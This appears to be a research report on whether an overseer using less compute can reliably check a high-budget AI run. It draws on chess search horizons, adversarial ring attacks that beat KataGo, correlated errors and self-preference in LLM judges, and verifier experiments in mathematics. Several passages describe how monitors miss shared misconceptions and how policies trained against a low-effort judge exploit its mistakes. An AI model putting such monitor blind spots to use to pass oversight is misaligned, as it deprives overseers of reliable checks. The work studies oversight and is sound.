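An overseer with little compute would be more useful if it could identify which of its verdicts needed a longer search. In an AlphaZero-style engine, an obvious signal is how the search's visits are spread across the candidate moves. The more they concentrate on one move, the more settled the choice seems.

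Braun tested this signal as a way to save computation during training, and it worked poorly. More search helped little when visits were widely scattered or the outcome was already settled. It helped most when one move had a moderate lead but the position was still contested. Rules that stopped the search once visits were concentrated enough tended to stop it in those contested positions.

A learned signal did somewhat better. Braun trained an extra network output to predict how much the result of a search with a given budget would differ from that of a deep search. A controller then moved visits to the positions where they seemed most useful. With roughly the same average compute, this closed about 23% of the gap to the deep search that a better allocation could have closed. Using the allocator in training lowered playing strength by about 60 to 100 Elo, but Braun suspects this was because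 the shallowly searched positions taught the network little, a problem an overseer wouldn't have. Such a predictor might therefore help an overseer decide which moves to recheck, though it would still miss many that need it.

### Sacrifices and the horizon

Even if it follows captures to the end, a shallow search can mistake a winning sacrifice for a blunder, as in the earlier example of a mate in five. Suppose White has a king on g1, a queen on c4 and a knight on h6, and Black has a king on h8, a rook on f8, a queen on b2 and pawns on g7 and h7. White moves the queen to g8, giving check. The king can't take the queen because the knight protects it, so Black has to capture with the rook. The knight then checkmates from f7, since Black's own rook and pawns block every escape.

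The combination ends in mate on the third ply, so a simple engine that stops after two counts only the loss of White's queen. Extending the search through captures doesn't help much, because the knight can take the rook on g8, but the king then takes the knight, and White is still down by about seven pawns' worth of material.

Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named this the horizon effect. The errors come from combining a fixed stopping rule with an evaluation that can't take account of what happens next.

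The effect can also make a bad move look good. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* presents an example from Berliner's thesis, in which Black's pawns are about to trap and capture a White bishop. Any human player can see that the bishop is lost. A program that looks three plies ahead can make a threat that Black has to answer. The threat and the reply use up two of the three plies, which pushes the loss of the bishop beyond its search. As a grader, the program would approve of such delaying moves, even those that give away a pawn without saving the bishop. In an audit, that approval would be a false acceptance, whereas the error on the g8 sacrifice would be a false alarm.

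Modern engines search checks more deeply and would find the mate on f7 at once, but longer lines cause the same problem. In one of its games against Stockfish, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5. According to a forum post in *AlphaZero*, a 20-ply search by Stockfish ranked the move seventh, at −0.51, against −0.27 for its first choice. By Guid and Bratko's measure, the move would have counted as an error of 0.24 pawns, more than twice Capablanca's average. At depth 52, after 193 billion nodes, Stockfish ranked the bishop move first and valued it at +1.01 or more. The solution to Plaskett's Puzzle, an endgame study that *Chess AI* (2021) used to test Stockfish and another engine, is 15 moves deep. Raising the overseer's budget extends its search horizon, but the high-budget run can still search beyond it.

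These errors are concentrated in sacrifices and long plans, where extra search is also most likely to find something new. Crafty's rankings held up because such moves were a small share of the thousands it graded, and because no champion seems to have relied on them enough for the errors to swap his rank with Steinitz's.

The champions were also not trying to score well with Crafty. Most played their matches before the program existed, and all wanted to beat their opponents. Crafty's mistakes therefore helped or hurt their scores largely by accident. A player who trained for a low score from Crafty could learn to avoid sound sacrifices that it undervalues and to play the delaying moves that it overvalues. Choosing the best-scoring of many outputs creates a similar pressure, even without training.

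## Mistakes a model makes at every budget

Some mistakes that a model makes with little compute are *slips*, which more compute would remove. For example, the model might stop searching one ply before a checkmate, or drop a minus sign and not check its work. Other mistakes are *misconceptions*, which come from the weights and remain at every budget the model can realistically have. A model that has learned a false rule may apply it whether it reasons for ten tokens or ten thousand.

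A low-budget overseer has some chance of catching the high-budget run's slips because it checks the work afresh, but it is unlikely to catch misconceptions that both share. The clearest example comes from the board game Go, where researchers trained a player specifically to exploit a program's errors.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, searches the way AlphaZero does and learned mostly by playing against itself.

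Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. The first version won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and trained again, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training.

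The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's network misjudges the danger to the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the loss only one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays poorly, and amateurs beat it.

Against a single KataGo network with different amounts of search, the adversary's results were:

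| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The difference between 82% and 72% could be due to chance, because each figure comes from only 50 games, but the fall from 97.3% to 72% is too large to be due to chance.

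A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally let a professional beat anyone. Leela Zero, a separately trained program, lost to the same trick. Models that different people trained in similar ways can therefore share a misconception.

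### Why more search helped only partly

If KataGo's network rates the ring as safe in every position the search evaluates, extra visits mostly average evaluations that share the same error. Search corrects the error only when it reaches a position close enough to the capture for the network to detect it.

Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 5,000 visits it found a winning move in two of them, with 50,000 in five, and with 500,000 in eight. More search therefore corrected most of these errors, though some required about 300 times the original budget.

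Those games came from an early version of the adversary. The final version, which had trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits, set its traps further in advance. KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 8.4 moves before it, compared with 6.4 against the early version. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

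In those five positions, even an overseer with a thousand times *more* compute than the run it was checking would have been wrong. A beginner who knew about the trick could have warned KataGo in time. With unlimited search, KataGo would never make a mistake, so whether an error counts as a misconception depends on how much compute is available.

In the positions that the high-budget run solved with 500,000 visits, an overseer with 1,600 visits might flag the winning move as a mistake, just as a shallow chess engine may flag a sound sacrifice.

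### What the defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, to start from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and lost all 50 games against a later network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against that network when the network used 4,096 visits.

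Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked newer KataGo networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, a new adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Another adversary won 56% against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, even though KataGo's developer had added examples of the previous attack to its training.

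Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. Playing at 65,536 visits, the final KataGo still lost 42% of games to an adversary trained with 26% as much compute.

The other defence used a different kind of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that such a network learns a local test of safety that fails on large rings. To test this explanation, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. At 65,536 visits, it still lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

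Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring. The variations look much alike to a person, but training KataGo on one did not protect it well against the next. Such rings seldom arise when KataGo plays itself, so it gets little practice with them. However, Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any single, fixed attack took little compute.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) introduced a network combining convolution and transformer layers, which was more robust but still vulnerable. KataGo moved its self-play training to transformers around the end of August 2026, but the vision transformer's losses give little reason to expect that this change alone will fix the weakness. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Go champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that August that people can now beat the best programs with deliberately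 silly play, even after giving them nine stones, though this is only anecdotal evidence.

### Measuring shared mistakes in language models

Two good language models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. To find out whether models make the same mistakes, researchers have to subtract this expected agreement. An established measure, error consistency, does so:

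k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose the two models are each right on 90% of questions, and are both right or both wrong on 91%. Then k = (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. They are both wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent, so each model shares more than half of its errors with the other.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure for multiple-choice questions. Error consistency treats two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. Their version, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), counts only matching answers, and it uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Observed agreement becomes the average over all questions of

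Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

where the sum runs over the options o. This is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The expected agreement changes to match. A CAPA of zero means that the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and higher values mean that their mistakes are more alike.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, but with accuracy held constant it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B,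 even though the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

Shared mistakes would produce this pattern, because a judge would approve wrong answers it would have given itself. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. Models adopted a wrong answer from another source more readily when they already leaned towards it. But Goel and colleagues observed similarity rather than manipulating it, so something else similar models share, such as style, could explain part of the effect.

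Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels also tended to gain less accuracy when the two models were more similar. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the correlation between similarity and the strong model's gain in accuracy (not the performance gap recovered) was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Some of the gain came from complementary knowledge, meaning knowledge that the weak model had and the strong one lacked. The strong model trained on weak labels correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the weak model got right and the strong model got wrong when trained on correct answers instead. A low-budget overseer has the same weights as the run it trains, so its labels should add little complementary knowledge.

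None of these experiments compared one model at two budgets. The nearest case may be Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). The Vision model builds on a text-only Llama model closely related to Llama 3.1 70B. When both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers.

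### Do judges favour their own answers?

Research on *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers, is closer to the case of a model overseeing itself. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes a dispute about the cause. Some researchers link self-preference to judges recognising their own writing, and others link it to judges preferring text they find predictable. Critics attribute most of the reported effect to flawed measurement.

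Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that earlier studies overstated how much judges favor their own answers. A judge tends to answer wrongly on questions it finds hard, and it might judge answers to those questions badly no matter who wrote them. They therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, and counted only the difference in votes as self-preference. In reproductions of four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

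On one dataset, Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and other models' inferior answers about as often, so it was probably guessing. Gemma 2 9B chose its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained after the correction.

This rebuttal is only partly good news for oversight, since a judge that approves everyone's wrong answers also approves its own. An operator can identify many of the cases where the judge is guessing by asking it again, because its verdict will often change, but this doesn't reveal a misconception, which produces the same verdict each time. The correction may also hide some misconceptions, because if the other model gives the same wrong answer for the same reason, the judge's approval of it cancels out.

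Later studies still find some self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined judges that check outputs against lists of criteria. It measured self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means none. Among the outputs that judges found most predictable, the ratio was 1.48 for coding tasks but only 1.03 for health questions. For code that a judge recognised as its own, the ratio was 1.88.

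In the newest replication, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions 0.32 to 2.94 places higher than outside judges did. The judges with the best answers were not the most biased. Misconceptions could lead a judge to rank its own answers higher without any favouritism. An unwanted aim acquired in training would be the same kind of shared error, because both runs of the model would have it.

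### When a second look helps

Suppose a high-budget run's work contains 100 errors, and the overseer misses 20 of them. If the misses are accidents, unrelated to the high-budget run's confidence or to what the overseer missed the first time, a second check finds 16 of them, but if all 20 are misconceptions the model has at every budget, it finds none. The high-budget run was probably confident about those misconceptions too, so its confidence wouldn't help the overseer find them.

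In an intermediate case, ten of the errors are misconceptions, and each check misses one in nine of the other 90:

| Cause of the 20 misses | Left after one check | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 20 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Half misconceptions | 20 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| All misconceptions | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With half misconceptions, further checks can never reduce the number below ten.

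Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. If two checks have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share of errors that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With both miss rates at 20%, this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The correlation ρ is 0 in the first row of the table, about 0.44 in the second and 1 in the third.

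Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models assess the same true and false claims, and read each model's verdicts from its internal activations. The average correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. In the example, two checks would leave about ten errors at the first correlation and eight at the second, so a second overseer from another developer would help only a little more than one from the same family. The benefit was just as small in their data. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in cross-family pairs, and with another way of reading the activations, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse. Two runs of one model presumably have a higher correlation, but the study did not test this.

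Misconceptions also become a larger share of the errors as the high-budget run gets more compute. Suppose a low-budget run makes 90 slips and has ten misconceptions, and a larger budget eliminates 80 of the slips, leaving ten of each. An overseer that catches eight of every nine slips but none of the misconceptions will catch 80 of the 100 errors in the low-budget work and about nine of the 20 in the high-budget work. Its catch rate falls from 80% to about 44%, even if it checks just as well and the remaining slips are no harder to spot.

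### What another budget, prompt or sample can change

Many errors do go away with more compute. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, one ring attack beat the network from the nine-round defence in 81% of games when the network used 512 visits, but in only 4% when it used 4,096. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which had no special training against those attacks. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned longer, though there were important exceptions.

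*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the difference arises because extra compute helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. KataGo's rings fit this explanation because they rarely arise in self-play.

Changing the prompt can also expose some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues presented claims in opposite pairs, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the check needs no answer key. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models' written answers shared. In the remaining cases, both models consistently accepted the false claim but at least one rejected the true one, so the check found no contradiction common to both.

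More samples help when their errors differ. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Gorbett and colleagues cite a similar result for judges, in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two votes. Repeated samples from one overseer would average out its random errors, but would probably do less than such a panel to correct errors it makes consistently.

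An operator could estimate how much of the problem is due to misconceptions by testing the overseer on a set of known errors, using several prompts and increasing budgets, and counting the errors it never catches. The set has to come from people, tests or other outside evidence, because rerunning the same model at full budget would miss the errors that the model makes at every budget.

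## Reasoning models checking mathematics at low and high effort

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark the errors in AI-written solutions to olympiad problems, then asked language models to find the same errors. They ran three of those models at several effort settings, so the same weights checked the same work with more and less compute. This kind of test shows which errors an overseer misses at each compute budget.

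### Labelling solutions step by step

The 80 problems came from recent competitions, and most required a proof or some other open-ended answer. GPT-5 at high effort, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions in numbered steps. Pandit and colleagues kept 200 of these solutions, with 1,860 steps in total.

The 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, spent more than 500 hours on the labels. They could consult the official solutions, the internet and mathematical software. A typical solution took 90 minutes to grade, and three rounds of review followed. A step passed only if its calculations and logic were correct and any theorem it used applied. A step that relied on an earlier error counted as wrong, even if its own reasoning was sound. By this standard, 42% of the steps were wrong, and only 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong step.

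Let a be the share of correct steps that a model accepts and b the share of wrong steps that it rejects. The false acceptance rate is then 1 − b. Pandit and colleagues combined the two shares into one score, which they call balanced F1:

score = 2ab / (a + b)

Random guessing scores 50%, and a model that approves everything scores 0%. Most of the weaker models came close to approving everything. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 98% of the correct steps but rejected only 10% of the wrong ones. GPT-5 at high effort accepted 94% of the correct steps and rejected 79% of the wrong ones.

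### What higher effort added

All three models did better with more reasoning:

| Model checking the steps | Score at low effort | Score at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.69 | 70.93 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.46 | 74.64 |
| GPT-5 | about 76.4 | 85.83 |

The low-effort figure for GPT-5 follows from its reported relative gain of 12.3%. The other two models are open-weight models from OpenAI.

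At high effort, gpt-oss-120B accepted 94.5% of the correct steps and rejected 61.7% of the wrong ones. If it accepted the same share of correct steps at low effort, its score of 61.46 implies it rejected only about 46% of the wrong ones. The choice of model mattered too, since GPT-5 at low effort scored slightly higher than gpt-oss-120B at high effort.

Judging whether a whole solution is correct is easier than finding its first wrong step, because the overseer can reject a flawed solution by flagging any of its steps. GPT-5 at high effort passed only ten of the 158 flawed solutions, though it also rejected six of the 42 sound ones. When Pandit and colleagues asked it to name the first wrong step, it did so correctly for 63% of the flawed solutions.

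The benchmark includes low-effort GPT-5 checking solutions by high-effort GPT-5, the arrangement this report is about. But the results for each effort level combine solutions from all three generators, so they don't show how well low-effort GPT-5 checked GPT-5's own solutions. At high effort, GPT-5 found errors in its own solutions more reliably than in Gemini's. Gemini had the most trouble finding errors in its own solutions, as one would expect if it made the same errors when checking as when solving.

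A low-effort judge can also be easier to exploit in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes judges trained to imitate a stronger judge's reasoning at low, medium or high effort. Models trained against the low-effort judge earned high scores sooner than those trained against the medium-effort one, but relied more on exploiting the judge's mistakes. The judges had different weights, so the result concerns their learned styles of reasoning rather than one model at several compute budgets.

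### One long check or many short ones

*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) calls one longer chain of reasoning sequential scaling and several independent attempts parallel scaling. Parallel checks are attractive because they can all run at once.

Pandit and colleagues tested whether combining several low-effort judgements works as well as one high-effort judgement. They had gpt-oss-20B judge each solution 32 times at low effort, then took a majority vote on every step within random groups of up to 16 judgements. The votes scored little better than a single low-effort judgement and far below a single high-effort one.

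A majority vote strengthens the tendency of the individual judgements. If 15 independent checks each have a 70% chance of catching an error, a majority catches it 95% of the time, but if each has a 30% chance, a majority catches it 5% of the time. By the same estimate as for the larger model, gpt-oss-20B caught fewer than half of the wrong steps at low effort. Voting would therefore have made it more reliable on the errors it usually caught and less reliable on those it usually missed, which could leave the average almost unchanged.

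Some checks also need a chain of deductions longer than a short run can complete. Suppose a proof states the thousandth term of a sequence in which each term depends on the one before. A run that can compute only 100 terms cannot check the claim. Ten such runs do enough arithmetic in total to reach the thousandth term, but each starts from the first term, so none gets past the hundredth. They could succeed if each run passed its results to the next, but that would be one long calculation split into parts. Pandit and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their result, since each step of a proof builds on earlier ones, but they didn't test it separately from the effect of voting on a lenient judge.

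A stricter rule would reject a step if any check flags it. If each check has a 30% chance of catching the error, 15 checks would catch it 99.5% of the time. But if each check also has a 5% chance of flagging a correct step, the rule would reject 54% of the correct steps.

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, used three different models to judge 1,000 olympiad solutions. Requiring all three to approve, instead of two, cut the share of bad proofs that passed from about 16% to 7%, but raised the share of good proofs rejected from 9% to 22%.

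### More checking for a better prover

The AI company DeepSeek found a way to use many parallel checks with fewer false alarms. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and score it 1, 0.5 or 0. They rewarded it more the closer its score came to a mathematician's. But the verifier could still earn a high reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaw, so they trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to decide whether the reported flaws were real. Adding the meta-verifier's ratings to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, without making the verifier's scores less accurate.

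The verifier's scores then served as the reward for training a model to write proofs. As that model improved, it produced proofs whose errors the verifier could miss in a single attempt. Shao and colleagues responded by spending more compute on checking:

1. The verifier analysed each new proof several times independently.
2. For every analysis that reported a flaw, the meta-verifier made several checks, and the report stood if most of them confirmed it.
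3. If enough confirmed analyses gave the proof its lowest score, that score became its label. If no analysis found a real flaw, the proof counted as correct. The remaining proofs went to human experts or were left out.

These labels became training data for the next verifier, which learned to find such errors with less searching. In the last two rounds of training, the new labels replaced human labels entirely. As in iterated amplification, the training signal came from a process that used more compute than the single run it trained.

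The finished model used the same weights to write and check proofs. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It then used the flaws it had found to revise the best proofs, until one passed all 64 checks or it had completed 16 rounds. Expert graders judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

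A flaw that each check has a 5% chance of finding would survive 64 independent checks about 4% of the time. With a 1% chance per check, it would survive 53% of the time, and a flaw the model can never detect would always survive. The rule would also reject nearly half of correct proofs if each check had even a 1% false alarm rate. It works only with a verifier that rarely invents flaws, which was the purpose of the meta-verifier's training.

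The model ran 64 checks for every proof, which is nearly the opposite of oversight with little compute. But Shao and colleagues also found that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, so an overseer with little compute might be able to confirm flaws it couldn't find itself.

When Shao and colleagues asked an earlier version of the proof writer to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They had to reward accurate self-assessment to correct this.

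### Better generators make subtler errors

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines how much harder errors become to find when the model writing the answers improves. Fifteen models answered 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then checked one another's answers without knowing the correct ones, which the researchers had.

On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared the models that produced the answers only on problems that all of them had answered wrongly at least once, so harder problems don't explain the difference.

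Weak models' wrong solutions more often contained contradictions or basic arithmetic mistakes, or never reached a final answer. Strong models' wrong solutions more often followed consistently from one early mistake, such as a missed case. The overseer has to find that mistake, because the steps after it look sound.

A better generator can therefore leave more errors undetected even though it makes fewer. If one generator gets 30 answers in 100 wrong and the overseer catches 68% of them, about ten wrong answers pass. If a better generator gets 15 wrong but the overseer catches only 17% of them, about twelve pass.

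As problems got harder, the models rejected more correct answers, but most models showed no clear trend in the share of wrong answers they caught. The models often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so they rejected correct answers when their own solutions were wrong. Such wrong solutions appeared in 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct answer to a hard problem.

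Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them too. This relationship was strongest for medium-difficulty problems. On hard mathematics problems, checking accuracy levelled off at around 65% as overseers got stronger, where guessing would give 50%.

Most of these models didn't reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with two that did, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. Unlike the other models, these two caught more errors on easier problems, but like the others, they found stronger generators' errors harder to spot. The experiments varied generator strength by changing the model, so they don't show that giving the same model more compute makes its errors harder to spot. It probably does to some extent, since extra compute removes slips but leaves misconceptions.

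### Varying both budgets at once

A direct test has to vary the effort of both the run that does the work and the run that checks it. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, did this with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams at low, medium and high effort, then graded all the answers three times at each setting. Low-effort Luna therefore graded high-effort Luna's answers. Mathematics was one of eight subjects, and the questions included essays, translations and drawings that the models described in words.

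Raising the effort from low to high had these effects, with scores as a share of full marks:

| | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the model's answers | 0.790 → 0.934 | Almost unchanged |
| Average score the model gave as a judge | +0.001 | +0.004 |
| Variation when regrading the same answer (standard deviation) | 0.080 → 0.038 | 0.038 → 0.026 |

Luna wrote much better answers at high effort, yet low-effort judges gave almost the same average scores as high-effort ones. Replacing the two judges that used the most compute with the two that used the least changed an answer's score by 0.019 on average and by 0.167 at most. A low-effort judge was less consistent from one grading to the next, which matters more for a single verdict than for an average.

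However, the judges had a lot of help from marking criteria and, for most questions, an official answer, which the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted from the exam papers at extra-high effort. Lin removed this help in stages on 12 of the questions. Lin measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that came from real differences between answers rather than from the judges. Removing only the criteria left reliability almost unchanged, at 0.888 compared with 0.880. When Lin removed the official answers too, reliability fell to 0.628, scores rose by 7.4% of full marks, and the judge's effort began to matter again.

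The study had no human graders, so it can't show how often individual grades were right. But the judges gave zero to every blank answer sheet and an average of 0.990 to the official answers.

More effort can improve a judge's verdicts even when the judge has a reference solution. Grayzel gave every judge a reference solution, and gpt-oss-120B's pass-or-fail verdicts agreed with human graders 72% of the time at minimal effort and 84% at the highest setting. A judge that marked every proof as failing would have agreed about 70% of the time, because most of the proofs were bad. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84% at both its default and high settings, although the high setting cost four times as much.

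An overseer rarely has an official answer, since an operator who had one would often not need the high-budget run. When many runs attempt the same task, the operator could generate one high-budget solution and have low-budget overseers compare the others with it. That solution might contain the same misconceptions as the work it helps to check. There seems to be no published experiment that varies both the solver's and the overseer's budgets on mathematical proofs without an answer key. Such an experiment would be the closest test of low-budget oversight.

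### Where checking is no easier than doing

Pandit and colleagues measured the share of steps each model got right and the share it judged correctly when checking its own solutions. The second share was higher on most problems, which they took as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a model that approved every step would have two equal shares, because it would judge all the right steps correctly and all the wrong ones incorrectly. The comparison therefore shows only that the models checked better than they would have by approving every step.

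The advantage of checking a fact over recalling it depends on how reliably the model can recall it. In *The Future of Facts*, GPT-5.4 gave the correct score for half of a sample of basketball games from around 2013. When asked to check a score, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. Models could usually both recall and check well-covered facts, such as recent stock-market prices, but could do neither reliably for old lottery numbers.

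A model can even be less accurate at checking answers than at giving them. The same researchers taught smaller models an invented fact, then trained them on a new version with a different answer. When asked the question, the models gave the new answer, but they still accepted the old one as correct.

More reasoning did little for factual checks. Moving from low to medium effort changed how often models judged true and false statements correctly:

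| Model | True statements accepted | False statements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82% → 90% | 64% → 61% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% → 91% | 54% → 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% → 86% | 83% → 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 78% → 63% | 56% → 63% |

With more effort, the GPT models accepted more statements, both true and false. GPT-5.4 mini's false acceptance rate rose from 46% to 57%. A model can derive a contradiction from the contents of a proof, but it usually has nothing from which to derive a basketball score it never learned.

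Results on other checking tasks are also mixed. In one test in *VerifierBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to check AI agents' work. Higher effort improved the programs for coding tasks but made them worse for tasks that depended on a system's state. In one group of tasks involving software tools, the high-effort programs accepted 63 more valid results than the low-effort ones, but they also added 128 false acceptances and corrected only three of the low-effort programs' false acceptances. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a judge looking for facts missing from AI-written clinical notes scored 0.828 with no reasoning effort and 0.813 at medium effort, where 0.5 is chance. The test covered only 38 pairs of notes, so the difference means little, but there is no sign that more reasoning helped.

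Models do especially poorly at judging research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between the two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above chance. In Sarah Wang's rerun in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one below it. *TASTE* measures only judging, so these results don't show whether writing a good proposal is easier than recognising one. A proposal's value depends partly on the results of experiments that nobody has run, which a larger reasoning budget can't supply.

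## Best-of-n: choosing among many outputs with an imperfect checker

In best-of-n, a model produces n outputs for the same task, a scorer rates each one, and the operator keeps the output with the highest rating. The scorer can use much less compute than the model uses to generate the outputs. For example, generating 100 solutions of 10,000 tokens each takes a million tokens, while a scorer that spends 200 tokens on each solution uses 20,000, which is a 50-fold compute gap.

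In best-of-n, the operator gets the output with the highest rating from the overseer, which tends to be one the overseer overrates. An ordinary audit doesn't create this bias, because the overseer checks whatever the high-budget run produced instead of choosing among outputs.

### Finding a right answer and recognising it

Best-of-n succeeds only if at least one output is right and the scorer picks a right one. *Coverage* is the share of tasks on which at least one of the n outputs is right. If each output has an independent chance p of being right, the chance that at least one is right is

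1 − (1 − p)^n

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that putting a model's average success rate into this formula gives too high a figure, because some tasks are much harder than others. For example, Llama 3 8B solves MATH benchmark problems 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts would give 96% coverage if the problems were all equally hard. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) puts the actual figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

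Coverage can still rise a long way. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 outputs per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, and the projects' own tests identified the working solutions. MATH has no such tests, so they tried selecting answers by a vote for the most common one, by a reward model (a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer), and by a combination of the two. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, Llama's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the selection method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%.

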